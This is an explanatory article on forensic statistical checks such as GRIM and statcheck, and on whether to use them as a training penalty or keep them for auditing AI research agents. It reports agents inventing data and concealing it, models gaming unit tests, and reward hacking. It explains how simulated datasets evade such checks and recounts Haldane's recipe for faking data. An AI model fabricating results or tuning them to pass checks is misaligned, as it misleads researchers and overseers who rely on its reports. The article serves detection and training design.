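# Statistical forensic checks for AI research agents: using them as a training penalty or keeping them for audit

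## Research agents, forensic checks and the two ways to use them

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments or analyses and writes a report of the results. Most are large language models with access to a computer. The model reads a task, writes and runs code, looks at the output and continues until it has something to report. Some of the numbers in these reports are false. An agent may copy a figure wrongly or attach it to the wrong experiment, and sometimes it fabricates a number that no experiment or analysis produced.

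Human researchers do all of this too, and statisticians and psychologists have developed tests that detect the traces in published papers. These forensic checks use reported numbers or data to find impossible or implausible values. Some of them need only a mean and a sample size. A developer of research agents could run the checks during training and lower the agent's score whenever a report fails one, or could run them only on the finished agent's reports. Choosing between the two requires knowing something about how training works and what the checks can detect.

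### How training rewards a report

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, training reinforces a false report as much as a true one if both score equally well. A board game is easy to score by whether the model wins. There is no such formula for good research, so some developers have a second language model grade the work.

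Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday in this way at Inherent, an AI laboratory, and describe it in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training changes), and practised on 242 tasks. In each task, it receives a published machine-learning paper with one results figure blacked out. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to redo the experiment, scaled down if necessary, and draw the missing figure. It can hand the coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and much of its job is directing that larger system.

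The judge, itself a coding agent, then has ten minutes to examine the code, the full record of the agent's actions, and the original figure for comparison. It can also rerun the code. It marks the attempt against a rubric, a scoring guide that another model wrote for that task, and gives five marks between 0 and 1. They cover how closely the figure matches the original, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and scientific integrity, meaning that the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat. The reward is the average of the five marks. Because the judge's marks vary from one reading to the next, Falck and colleagues average three readings. They hide the rubric from the agent so that it cannot tailor its work to the criteria.

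Faraday makes eight attempts at each task in a batch. The training method, a variant of an algorithm called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group and makes the better ones more likely. Because only relative standing counts, training can favor a dishonest attempt over an honest one. An attempt that scores 0.9 on four criteria and zero for integrity averages 0.72, while an honest attempt with full marks for integrity and 0.6 on the other four averages 0.68. In practice, a judge that detected the cheating would probably mark down the experiment too, but a judge that missed it would give the dishonest attempt an even larger lead.

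Faraday scored higher with its judge than the coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from a separate set of papers that apply AI to other sciences. It only matched the Claude agent on integrity. The judge's rankings correlated only modestly with those of human experts, at 0.19 (1 means identical rankings), compared with 0.30 between two humans. Falck and colleagues had picked the tasks for this comparison because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, so they were hard cases. Even so, the training recipe works. The reward is an ordinary sum, so a developer could add or subtract further terms. It contains no forensic check, but adding one would take only a few lines of code.

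### Impossible means: the GRIM test

An impossible statistic is a reported value that no dataset of the stated kind and size could produce. It proves that something in the report is wrong, provided the report describes its data correctly. An implausible statistic is one that real data could produce but very rarely would. It is grounds for suspicion, but honest researchers will occasionally report one.

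The best-known check for impossible values is GRIM, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, designed it for psychology, where people often answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7 and the researcher reports the average. Suppose 20 people answer and the report gives their mean as 3.48. Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too, but 3.48 × 20 = 69.6. The nearest whole totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so no set of 20 answers has a mean of 3.48.

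Rounding does not rescue the figure. Any mean that rounds to 3.48 lies between 3.475 and 3.485, so the total would lie between 69.5 and 69.7, and there is no whole number in that gap. In general, for a mean M given to D decimal places and a sample of N, the check looks for a whole number S in the range

(M − 0.5 × 10^−D) × N ≤ S < (M + 0.5 × 10^−D) × N

and the mean fails if there is none.

The same arithmetic determines how often GRIM catches an invented mean. With 20 people, possible means go up in steps of 1/20 = 0.05, so the two digits after the decimal point can take only 20 of 100 values (00, 05, 10 and so on up to 95). Someone who invents a mean and picks those digits at random has an 80% chance of picking an impossible ending. For means reported to two decimal places, roughly 100 − N endings are impossible, so the test gets weaker as the sample grows. With 75 people, an invented mean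 passes 75% of the time. With 100 people, the steps are 0.01, every ending is possible, and GRIM catches nothing.

Several invented means in one report are easier to catch than one. Brown and Heathers calculate that six wrong means from samples of 75 would all pass only 17.8% of the time. For two random means from samples of 20, the figure is 4%. But these rates assume that the inventor ignores the sample size. Someone who prefers round figures and writes 3.25 or 3.50 will pass at N = 20 even without knowing the test exists.

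Questionnaires are rare in machine learning, but GRIM works for any average of whole numbers, including a model's accuracy on a test, where each answer counts as 0 or 1. Brown and Heathers point out that a percentage with one decimal place is equivalent to a proportion with three, so GRIM can test it for samples up to 1,000. On a test of 500 questions, an accuracy of 71.3% is impossible because 356 correct answers give 71.2% and 357 give 71.4%. Half of all one-decimal percentages are impossible at that size. If the agent averages five runs of the same test, however, the divisor becomes 2,500 and GRIM can't rule out any one-decimal percentage. GRIM loses power in the same way when a questionnaire averages several items, because the sample size has to be multiplied by the number of items.

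Brown and Heathers tried the GRIM test on 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 contained means that it could check, and 36 of these had at least one impossible mean; 16 had several. They requested the data for 21 of the articles and received nine datasets. Each dataset confirmed at least one reporting error, and two of the articles needed extensive corrections. The failed checks therefore reflected real errors, mostly careless ones.

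They can also be false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sets out the conditions for using GRIM and gives examples of people ignoring them. In one dispute, a critic applied the test to ratings of how attractive men found various odours, and several means looked impossible. The researchers replied that each score was an average of two or three ratings per odour, so the right divisor was two or three times the number of participants, and some of the failures disappeared. Dropping a final zero can also change the result, since for 16 people a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not. According to the preprint, a single failure should be treated as an inconsistency under stated assumptions, never as proof of fabrication. James Heathers, one of GRIM's inventors, gives a similar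 warning in a 2025 handbook on these methods, according to a review by the biostatistics author Harvey Motulsky (*Book Review*). A false alarm leads to some wasted correspondence for a human investigator, but in training it would lower the reward for an honest report.

### Checks on p-values, spreads and digits

Statcheck is a program that checks p-values, roughly as GRIM checks means. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were really no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. Psychology reports usually print a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value. The first two determine the third. For example, a comparison of two groups of 20 people might give t(38) = 2.10, where 38 is the 40 participants minus one for each group. For a t distribution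 with 38 degrees of freedom, the probability of a value beyond 2.10 in either direction is about 0.04, so a reported p = .04 is consistent. A reported p = .01 would be an error that leaves the result significant, while p = .06 would be an error that changes the conclusion.

Statcheck searches a text for results in this standard format, recomputes each p-value and flags the ones that disagree. The flagged combinations are impossible, except that an honest one-sided test halves the p-value and can look like an error. *Statistical inconsistency*, scriptorium's overview for a project on AI tools that critique manuscripts, summarises the largest application, a 2016 study of more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the papers that used such tests had at least one inconsistency. About one in eight had an error large enough that it might change a conclusion, and the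 errors tended to favour significance. Psychology journals have since used Statcheck on submissions.

GRIMMER extends GRIM from the mean to the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, noticed that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of whole-number data can take only certain values, which form a repeating pattern for nearly all sample sizes. With five data points, the possible variances begin 0, 0.16, 0.24, 0.4, 0.56. Each variance is possible only with certain means. A reported variance of 0.2 could be rounded from 0.16 or 0.24, but 0.16 requires a mean ending in .2 or .8, and 0.24 requires one ending in .4 or .6. A variance of 0.2 with a mean of 1.0 is therefore impossible. GRIMMER first checks that the mean passes GRIM, then that the variance fits the pattern, and then that the two are compatible. It works best with small samples,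 small standard deviations and many decimal places.

For yes/no data, coded as 1 and 0, the mean and the sample size determine the standard deviation. DEBIT, the descriptive binary test, checks whether the three reported values are consistent. The documentation page *DEBIT*, for the free software package scrutiny (2026), gives the example of a mean of 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.18 and a sample of 20. The formula √(p(1 − p) × N/(N − 1)), where p is the mean and N is the sample size, gives 0.49, so 0.18 is impossible. The package also runs GRIM and GRIMMER. A developer who wanted to check every report an agent writes in training would have to extract the right numbers from the text, but the calculations take very little computing.

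SPRITE works in the opposite direction and tries to rebuild the data. *Recovering data from summary statistics*, by Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, explains that the program starts from a random set of answers with the correct mean. It then picks pairs of answers and moves one up and the other down, which changes the spread but not the mean, until the standard deviation matches the reported one. Unlike GRIM, it takes account of the ends of the scale. If ten people answer on a scale from 1 to 5 and their mean is 4.9, nine must have answered 5 and one must have answered 4, so the standard deviation can only be 0.32, and SPRITE can expose any other reported value as impossible. More often it finds datasets that fit but look odd, for instance with nearly everyone at one end of the scale, which shows only that the numbers are implausible. Because the search is random, a failure to find any dataset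 is strong evidence of impossibility but not quite proof.

The remaining two checks find only implausible values. Carlisle's baseline test applies to clinical trials that assign patients to groups at random. Before treatment, the groups should differ in age, weight and other characteristics only by chance, so the p-values from testing these differences should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many p-values near 1 mean that the groups are suspiciously alike, and too many near 0 mean that they differ more than chance would explain. John Carlisle's first such analysis, in 2012, helped to confirm fraud by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Heathers and colleagues report that Fujii had more than 180 retracted papers by 2018. In 2017 Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 trials, and according to scriptorium, about 6% had baseline figures too similar or too different to be plausibly random. Carlisle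 stressed that a flagged trial could have an innocent explanation, and later critics found the method sensitive to its assumptions.

Last-digit tests use a similar idea. In a measurement such as 147.3, the final digit is often mostly noise, so over many measurements each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about a tenth of the time. People who make up numbers tend to favour some digits over others. Walter and Richards, in *Legal Defenses to the Use of Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, describe how the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct inquiries in publicly funded health research, looks for this with a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones. Uneven digits can also have innocent causes, such as a nurse rounding blood pressures to the nearest 5, so the Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication* goes too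 far in treating them as falsified numbers. The test also relies on the human tendency to favour certain digits, which an agent will not show if it draws its fake measurements from a random number generator.

### How well the checks detect fraud

Most research on these methods concerns the errors they find. In a master's thesis at York University in Canada, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) instead tested whether the methods can tell a fraudulent paper from an honest one. He collected 70 psychology articles that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data, and 366 control articles on similar subjects, generally from the same journals and years. He then ran GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck on whatever numbers each article made available.

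He added two checks for implausible values. The first, p-value analysis, examines the significant p-values in an article. A real effect produces many very small p-values, so a cluster just under .05 is suspicious. The second compares effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation.

| Measure | Retracted articles | Control articles |
|---|---|---|
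| Means that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation pairs that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Tests with a p-value error that left the conclusion standing | 5.87% | 9.27% |
| Tests with a p-value error that changed the conclusion | 0.87% | 1.77% |
| Articles that p-value analysis flagged | 0% | 3.09% |
| Median effect size (Cohen's d, ignoring sign) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

GRIM and GRIMMER barely separated the fraudulent articles from the honest ones. Statcheck found fewer errors in the fraudulent articles, and p-value analysis flagged only honest ones. Effect sizes separated the groups better, because they were typically much larger in the fraudulent articles. But when Crone compared individual retracted articles with their own controls, the difference was significant in only 19 of 36 cases.

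Crone lists some of the study's weak points. He extracted the numbers alone, the articles came largely from social psychology, and they seldom stated group sizes, so he had to estimate them from the design. He suspects that these estimates made GRIM miss errors. But a wrong group size should usually make a correct mean look impossible, which would push the pass rate well below 98%. It seems more likely that most estimates were right, or that many groups were so large that almost any mean would pass.

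Crone's explanation for the statcheck result is that people who fake data report it carefully to avoid suspicion. A simpler explanation is that if someone invents a spreadsheet of answers and runs ordinary software on it, the means, standard deviations and p-values will agree with one another without any special care, because the software calculated them from the same data. This is consistent fabrication, meaning invented results whose numbers fit together and so pass forensic checks. An honest researcher who types figures into a manuscript by hand can easily do worse on these checks by mistyping a number.

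An earlier experiment by Chris Hartgerink and colleagues, which Crone summarises, supports the same conclusion. Hartgerink's team asked psychologists to fabricate results for studies whose real data the team had. Checks on effect sizes, the similarity of standard deviations and the correlations between variables distinguished real data from fake most reliably. P-value analysis did little better than chance.

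This evidence doesn't settle how well the checks would work on AI agents. A language model can put an invented mean in a results table without any dataset behind it, real or fake, and GRIM catches 80% of such means at N = 20. GRIM may well find more fabrication in the reports of an agent that has never been exposed to the test than it found among Crone's retracted articles. Whether that lasts depends on whether the developer uses failed checks as a training penalty or keeps the checks for audit.

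### Penalty or audit

A training penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward during reinforcement learning when a check fails. If R is the reward from the judge, F the number of failed checks and λ the penalty for each, the agent trains on R − λF. With λ = 0.1, a report with one impossible mean that the judge scores at 0.70 gets 0.60. In a group of eight attempts, that reduction can easily change whether training makes the report more or less likely.

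An agent that has invented a mean of 3.48 from 20 participants can avoid the 0.1 penalty in several ways. It can run the experiment and report the result, as the developer hopes. It can also change the mean to 3.50, or round it to 3.5, since GRIM has no power with one decimal place once N reaches 10. Or it can keep the mean and claim 25 participants, because 87/25 is exactly 3.48. Running the experiment takes time and may give a dull result that the judge marks lower, whereas the other changes take a few keystrokes. The reward R − λF therefore doesn't favour the honest route unless the judge can tell real results from invented ones. Changing the numbers to avoid the penalty is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

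Under Goodhart's law, a measure that people or machines optimise may stop tracking what it measured. GRIM failures track false numbers because whoever produces a false number is not usually thinking about divisibility by N. Optimising to pass GRIM can break that connection and leave the false numbers in place. But if honest reporting is the easiest way to pass, the penalty will produce honest reports, and the failure rate will still track false numbers.

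Penalizing implausible values has the added drawback of punishing some honest results. A check that flags the most extreme 5% of what chance produces will flag about one honest result in twenty. The agent then loses reward for truthfully reporting unusual findings, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to make the findings look more usual. Penalizing impossible values avoids this problem as long as the sample sizes and scales are right.

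Falck and colleagues make a related argument for their judge. They write that a reward formula set in advance "becomes a fixed target for manipulation", while a judge that reads the whole attempt afterwards is a moving target. Forensic checks are fixed targets too, with published formulas and free software to run them. Faraday's record gives the argument some support, since reviewers found it less likely than its rivals to hard-code the expected result. But they were reviewing the attempts where the judge had scored Faraday furthest ahead of its rivals, and Falck and colleagues leave open whether the approach will limit reward hacking at a larger scale.

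A held-out audit is a check used only to judge the trained agent, never to compute its training reward. Suppose that 12 in every 100 of an agent's reports fail GRIM before training and none fail afterwards. If GRIM was part of the reward, the agent may have stopped inventing numbers, or it may have started inventing numbers that pass the check, and the failure rate can't show which. If the developer kept GRIM out of the reward, the agent was never rewarded for passing it, so the fall is better evidence that the reports have become more accurate. However, the developer gives up any corrective effect during training. An agent that gains reward by inventing results will keep doing so, and the audit will reveal this only after training.

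## A worked example: an agent whose experiment found nothing

A hypothetical research agent is asked to test whether a breathing exercise improves concentration. Twenty people rate their concentration from 1 to 7 before and after the exercise. The average rating is 4.10 before and 4.15 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The grader gives a reward of 1 for a positive result and 0.4 for an honest null, meaning a truthful report that the exercise had no detectable effect. The agent has three options. It can report the null. It can invent a higher second mean, such as 4.87, and type it into the results table. Or it can write a short program that generates 20 fake pairs of ratings with a clear improvement, and report the statistics from those pairs.

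The gap between 1 and 0.4 is an assumption. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a position paper on publication bias in AI science, leaves for future work how language-model judges score positive and null results that are equally well supported. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that agents lean towards positive findings. But in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The example therefore applies only to graders that prefer positive results, which may or may not be common.

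### What each option pays

Without a check, inventing the mean gives the agent the highest net reward, 1. Reporting honestly gives 0.4, and simulating the dataset gives 1 − c, where c is the extra effort of simulating, in the same units as the reward.

Now the developer adds GRIM with a penalty of 1. With 20 people, GRIM catches 80% of carelessly invented means, so the average reward for inventing one falls to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, less than the reward for honesty. With a penalty below 0.75, inventing would still earn more than honesty, and with a penalty of 0.1 its average reward would be 0.92. With 75 people, GRIM would catch only a quarter of invented means, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.4 to make honesty the better choice.

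Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive the general rule for institutions, such as lenders, that can verify what applicants tell them. Faking is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection times the loss if caught reaches the gain from faking over the honest alternative. In their numerical example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught. When the lender detects 5% of false reports, the average cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40% detection, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. For the agent's invented mean, the detection probability of 0.8 times the loss of 1 exceeds the gain of 0.6, so the penalty deters faking.

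The probability of detecting the simulated dataset is zero. Every statistic is calculated from the same fake ratings, so the results are consistent and pass GRIM, and they would also pass GRIMMER and statcheck. Simulating the data still yields a reward of 1 − c, and a larger penalty makes no difference because the agent never incurs it. Honest reporting yields a higher reward only if c is above 0.6.

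### Why simulating costs an agent so little

An agent that writes code has already written the program that reads the ratings, calculates the means and tests the difference. It can fake the study by adding a few lines that generate random ratings and running the same program on them. This takes seconds and almost no computing power. Unless the grader reads the code and marks the report down for the fake data, c is close to zero.

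Agents already make up data when real data are missing. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven language models 33 research tasks with built-in obstacles to honest completion. One data file contained nine column headings and no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration levels and bearing temperatures for four machines that did not exist, and recommended a maintenance schedule. The script that generated the data was named and structured like an ordinary data-preparation script.

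Yang and colleagues ran the three missing-data tasks 63 times in total. The agents completed the report with synthetic data in 36 runs (57%) and failed to disclose it in 13 (21%). The prompt forbade them to stop or report failure. When Yang and colleagues removed that instruction, the agents still used synthetic data in 35 of 63 runs but concealed it in only two (3%). Pressure to finish seems to have affected concealment much more than the use of synthetic data. A reward that is more than twice as large for a positive result also puts pressure on an agent, though the experiment didn't test this.

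Similar cases have occurred in several fields. *PRBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers. Agents whose simulations crashed wrote output files using hardcoded values or hand-fitted curves. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that, after a download failed, agents in an earth-science project filled variables named like model output with random numbers. The project now blocks any code with this pattern. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that could not read a table of animal growth data. It reconstructed the averages from an assumed baseline, then ran standard software on them to get effect sizes and a p-value of 0.047.

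These cases show that agents can easily simulate data, but none involved a forensic penalty, so they don't show how often a penalty would push agents to do it. The fabricated growth-data report scored only 0.21, and *PRBench* links fabrication to very low accuracy scores, but the *PRBench* graders had correct results to compare with. A new experiment on a breathing exercise has no known correct result, so a plausible fabricated improvement of 0.8 points would look like any other finding.

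### What a failure rate of zero means

Suppose the agent fabricates 20 of every 100 reports and honest reports never fail GRIM. If the agent invents the means carelessly, 16 of the 20 fabricated reports fail. Of the 84 reports that pass, four (4.8%) are fabricated. After training with the penalty, the agent may have switched to simulated data or become honest.

| What the agent does in the 20 reports | Reports that fail GRIM | Fabricated share of reports that pass |
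|---|---|---|
| Invents means carelessly | 16% | 4.8% |
| Simulates datasets | 0% | 20% |
| Reports honestly | 0% | 0% |

The failure rate falls to zero in both cases. But if the agent has switched to simulation, a report that passes is about four times as likely to be fabricated as before training, and the check no longer removes any of the false reports.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The proof concerns an automatic check that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones, and a monitor with the complete training record, including every response, every verdict and the model's parameters. An accepted response gets the same verdict whether it is correct or wrong, so the record has the same statistical distribution whether or not wrong responses are getting through. No monitor can therefore tell from the record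 alone whether the check is accepting wrong responses. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness. Someone who opens the agent's code and finds a random-number generator where the ratings should be has such information.

### Checking a random share of reports

A provenance check compares a reported number with the logged run that supposedly produced it, so it can catch a simulated dataset that passes GRIM. Suppose the check catches every fabrication but takes too many resources to run on every report. The developer checks a random share q of reports and sets the penalty at 5. Even if simulating data takes no effort (c = 0), the average reward for fabricating is 1 − 5q. Honest reporting earns more once q exceeds 12%.

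Only the product of q and the penalty matters in this calculation, so a penalty of 50 would allow a checking rate of just over 1.2%. Real checks sometimes flag honest nulls, though, and a higher penalty makes those mistakes more harmful. A penalty of 5 reduces the reward for a wrongly flagged null from 0.4 to −4.6, and a penalty of 50 reduces it to −49.6. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that isn't itself harmed by false accusations will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while one concerned with everyone's welfare will check more and punish less harshly. They also find that checking beyond the level that deters faking only harms honest people.

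The 12% threshold also assumes that training follows the average reward, but common versions of GRPO divide the difference between each attempt's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight attempts report the null and one fabricates a positive result. Under the formula in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, the fabricated attempt gets a normalised score of +2.47 if it goes undetected and −2.47 if the check catches it. The negative score is the same for any penalty above 0.6, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. The developer would therefore have to check more than half of such attempts to discourage them. If the method subtracts the group average without dividing, the threshold is 12% again.

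Li and colleagues tested random checks on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with programming problems. The model received a reward of 3.5 for passing the tests and 0.5 for a well-formed solution that failed. It could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the grader would then run. A stronger check covered a third of the passing attempts and cut the reward for a detected cheat to −2.5. The average reward for cheating was then 3.5 − 6 × 0.33 = 1.52, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. When Li and colleagues picked individual attempts at random for this check, cheating rose from 24% of attempts to between 46% and 56% late in training.

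They had much better results when they first checked the groups with the fewest passing attempts. Cheating fell nearly to zero within about ten training steps, and they needed about half as many verdicts in total. GRPO gives the largest boost to a cheat that passes while most of its group fails, so catching that cheat helps most. In the breathing example, a developer would first check the single positive report in a group of null results.

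Much lower audit rates can work under other assumptions. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 human laboratories that earned a payoff for every positive result, true or false. Without audits, competition drove the laboratories to the lowest possible level of care in 99.8% of simulations. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations. But the auditors closed any laboratory whose false-positive rate was in the worst third, and the model assumed that an audit would also make related laboratories more careful. Most of the benefit came from that assumption. Barnett and colleagues intended the audits to encourage good practice, not to catch fraud.

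### Paying more for an honest null

The developer can also reduce the gain from fabricating by raising v, the reward for an honest null. If simulating data takes no effort, fabricating gains 1 − v. Raising v from 0.4 to 0.7 halves this gain to 0.3, and with a penalty of 5 the developer then needs to check only 6% of reports, assuming training follows the average reward. At v = 0.9 the figure is 2%. At v = 1 fabricating gains nothing, so if simulating takes even slight effort, honesty is the better choice without a check.

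However, a generous reward for null results may encourage the agent to stop trying. A similar risk arises in question answering, where developers must decide how much to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer. The model had rarely abstained before, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in one test and 27.5% in another. The paper interprets this as sensible caution on questions the model would have got wrong. *KARL* (2026) reports a worse outcome with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Models often learned to abstain on every question, and when all the attempts in a group earned the same reward, training had no differences to learn from. One remedy, in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026),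 is to base the reward for abstaining on one minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, so that abstaining on an easy question earns little.

Getting a null result takes more work than admitting ignorance, but an agent can make one likely by running a weak experiment. A before-and-after comparison of 20 people will miss a real improvement of half a standard deviation more than 40% of the time. Some collaborators on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argued that settling too early on a negative result resembles reward hacking. A developer could therefore give full reward only for null results from experiments large enough to have found an effect. The agent could still fake a large experiment that found nothing, so the developer would still need provenance checks.

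### When evaluation produces real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator who sees only results can get someone to do honest work. In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to the test mark and 2 to the homework mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. (The model also allows for diminishing returns.) Cheating or copying raises a single mark faster than studying does, but raising both marks as much as an hour of studying would takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. A teacher who weights the two marks correctly can therefore make studying the student's best choice.

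If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match the results of an hour of study in 48 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading rule that rewards higher marks can then get the student to study. More generally, if some mix of other activities produces results at least as good for less effort, a rational agent will put no effort into the honest activity. If no such mix exists, rewarding a weighted sum of the results is enough to get the agent to do it.

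The model assumes smoothly rising scores and perfect optimisation, so it fits the research agent only loosely, but it helps to explain why adding forensic checks can fail. Someone who invents statistics by hand has to satisfy each check separately, so each added check makes faking more laborious. A simulated dataset passes all of them at once, so adding more checks of this kind doesn't make simulation any harder. A provenance check does, because the simulated data did not come from the logged experiment.

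The student can raise test marks by studying, but the research agent can't make a useless breathing exercise work by experimenting carefully. A careful experiment on that exercise will produce a positive result only by chance. If the grader gives extra marks for positive results, the agent can reliably earn them here only by faking. It can earn marks for a sound design and an adequate sample honestly, whatever the experiment finds.

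## Haldane's 1941 recipe for faking data that pass the tests

An agent can simulate a dataset that passes GRIM with a few lines of code, but in 1941 anyone who wanted invented data to satisfy a statistician had to do the arithmetic by hand. That year, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane explained how in a comic essay, *The Faking of Genetical Results* (1941), in which a young biologist who needs a fellowship asks a corrupt mathematician how to invent the results of breeding experiments. Although the story is comic, its statistics are serious. Haldane's *Note on the preceding analysis of Mendelian segregations* (1939) had already shown that a fuller analysis of another paper's breeding data could yield more information.

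The essay starts from the fact that honest counts differ more than people expect. Suppose two families of 25 mice should have the same ratio of black to white, but one has 10 black and 15 white while the other has 15 black and 10 white. A gap that large arises by chance about 26% of the time. A biologist who doesn't know this may be tempted to report 12 black and 13 white in one family and the reverse in the other.

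He may also, less blatantly, leave out real data. Suppose he expects equal numbers of black and white mice but finds a family with 19 black and 6 white. He remembers that the cage door seemed loose and leaves the family out. A split at least that uneven has a probability of only 0.0146 in any one family, but there is about a one in four chance of seeing at least one among 20 families. He has invented nothing, but the remaining data now fit the theory better than they should.

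### Faking the total

The mathematician first advises the student to breed a few real animals, "to see if your hypothesis is anywhere near the facts". The student should then invent counts that miss the predictions by a believable amount. Haldane's example is a hedgehog that comes in four colours. Under the 9:3:3:1 ratio, a standard prediction of Mendel's theory for two independently inherited traits, 160 offspring should include 90 red, 30 green, 30 blue and 10 purple. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the reported counts (A) are from the expected ones (E):

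χ² = the sum, over the four colours, of (A − E)² / E

Perfect agreement gives zero, and a worse fit gives a larger number. In genuine data, the term for each colour averages 1 minus that colour's share of the population, so the sum of the four terms averages 4 − 1 = 3. The standard error, the usual spread around this average, is √6, or about 2.4.

Haldane's mathematician recommends counts that give a χ² anywhere between 1 and 6, and calls this faking of the first order. If the expected counts are 90, 30, 30 and 10, a faker could report 96, 27, 24 and 13, which gives 36/90 + 9/30 + 36/30 + 9/10 = 2.8. A statistician looking for bad fits would usually object only to a χ² above 7.8. A more timid faker might report 91, 30, 29 and 10, for a χ² of 0.04. Honest experiments of this size come that close to the prediction less than once in 200 times.

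Reporting exactly the expected numbers is safe only in small samples. The probability of getting exactly 9, 3, 3 and 1 in 16 offspring is

16! / (9! × 3! × 3! × 1!) × (9/16)⁹ × (3/16)⁶ × (1/16) ≈ 0.025

The online copy of the essay gives this probability as just under 0.04, but the formula printed there also gives 0.025. At either value, an exact match could easily happen. With 160 offspring, the chance of one falls to about one in 1,100, and with 1,600 it is about one in 35,000.

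The recommended χ² range of 1 to 6 has its own weakness, because only about 69% of honest experiments fall inside it, with 20% below and 11% above. A student who faked ten experiments and kept every one inside the range would have a record that ten honest experiments produce only 2.4% of the time.

### Faking the families and the deviations

Geneticists often report each family separately, which gives a statistician more to test. Suppose the student divides the acceptable totals of 96, 27, 24 and 13 among ten families of 16, each with expected counts of 9, 3, 3 and 1.

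| Families | Red | Green | Blue | Purple | χ² for each family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Three | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| One | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Over n families, the χ² values should add up to about 3n, with a standard error of √(6n). For ten families, that is about 30 with a standard error of 7.7, but the student's values add up to only 6.7. The student has spread the irregularity too evenly. In real families of this size, more than a third would have no purple hedgehogs, whereas every family in the table has one or two.

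Second-order faking means choosing the family counts so that this sum comes out right. The mathematician adds that a sum that is too high is better than one that is too low, presumably because a slightly poor fit looks like ordinary laboratory trouble.

A student who has learned this rule might give every family a χ² close to 3, with each colour contributing about its average share. The total would be as expected, but the contributions would be too alike. In honest data from large families, about 38% of the contributions would be less than a quarter of the average size, and about 5% would be more than four times the average. Third-order faking gives the 4n contributions this uneven spread. A statistician can test the spread by comparing the mean of the contributions' squares, the mean of their cubes and so on with the values that theory predicts. Again, the student should come near those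 values "but not too near".

Each additional test makes faking much more work. One χ² takes a few minutes by hand. Ten families of four colours have 40 contributions to χ², and changing one count to improve their spread also changes the family's χ², the sum over families and the overall total, all of which must stay believable. Haldane's mathematician tells the student not to worry much about the higher orders, because the only examiners likely to check are Haldane himself and R. A. Fisher, the leading statistician of the day.

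At the end of the essay, Haldane stops joking and says that people find it very hard to imitate the disorder of nature. He adds that statisticians had designed their tests to find fits that were too bad, and that these tests might not be well suited to finding ones that were too good. He thought the number of independent tests of randomness that could be run on a dataset grew slowly with its size, perhaps as the logarithm of the number of observations.

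### When the fit is too good

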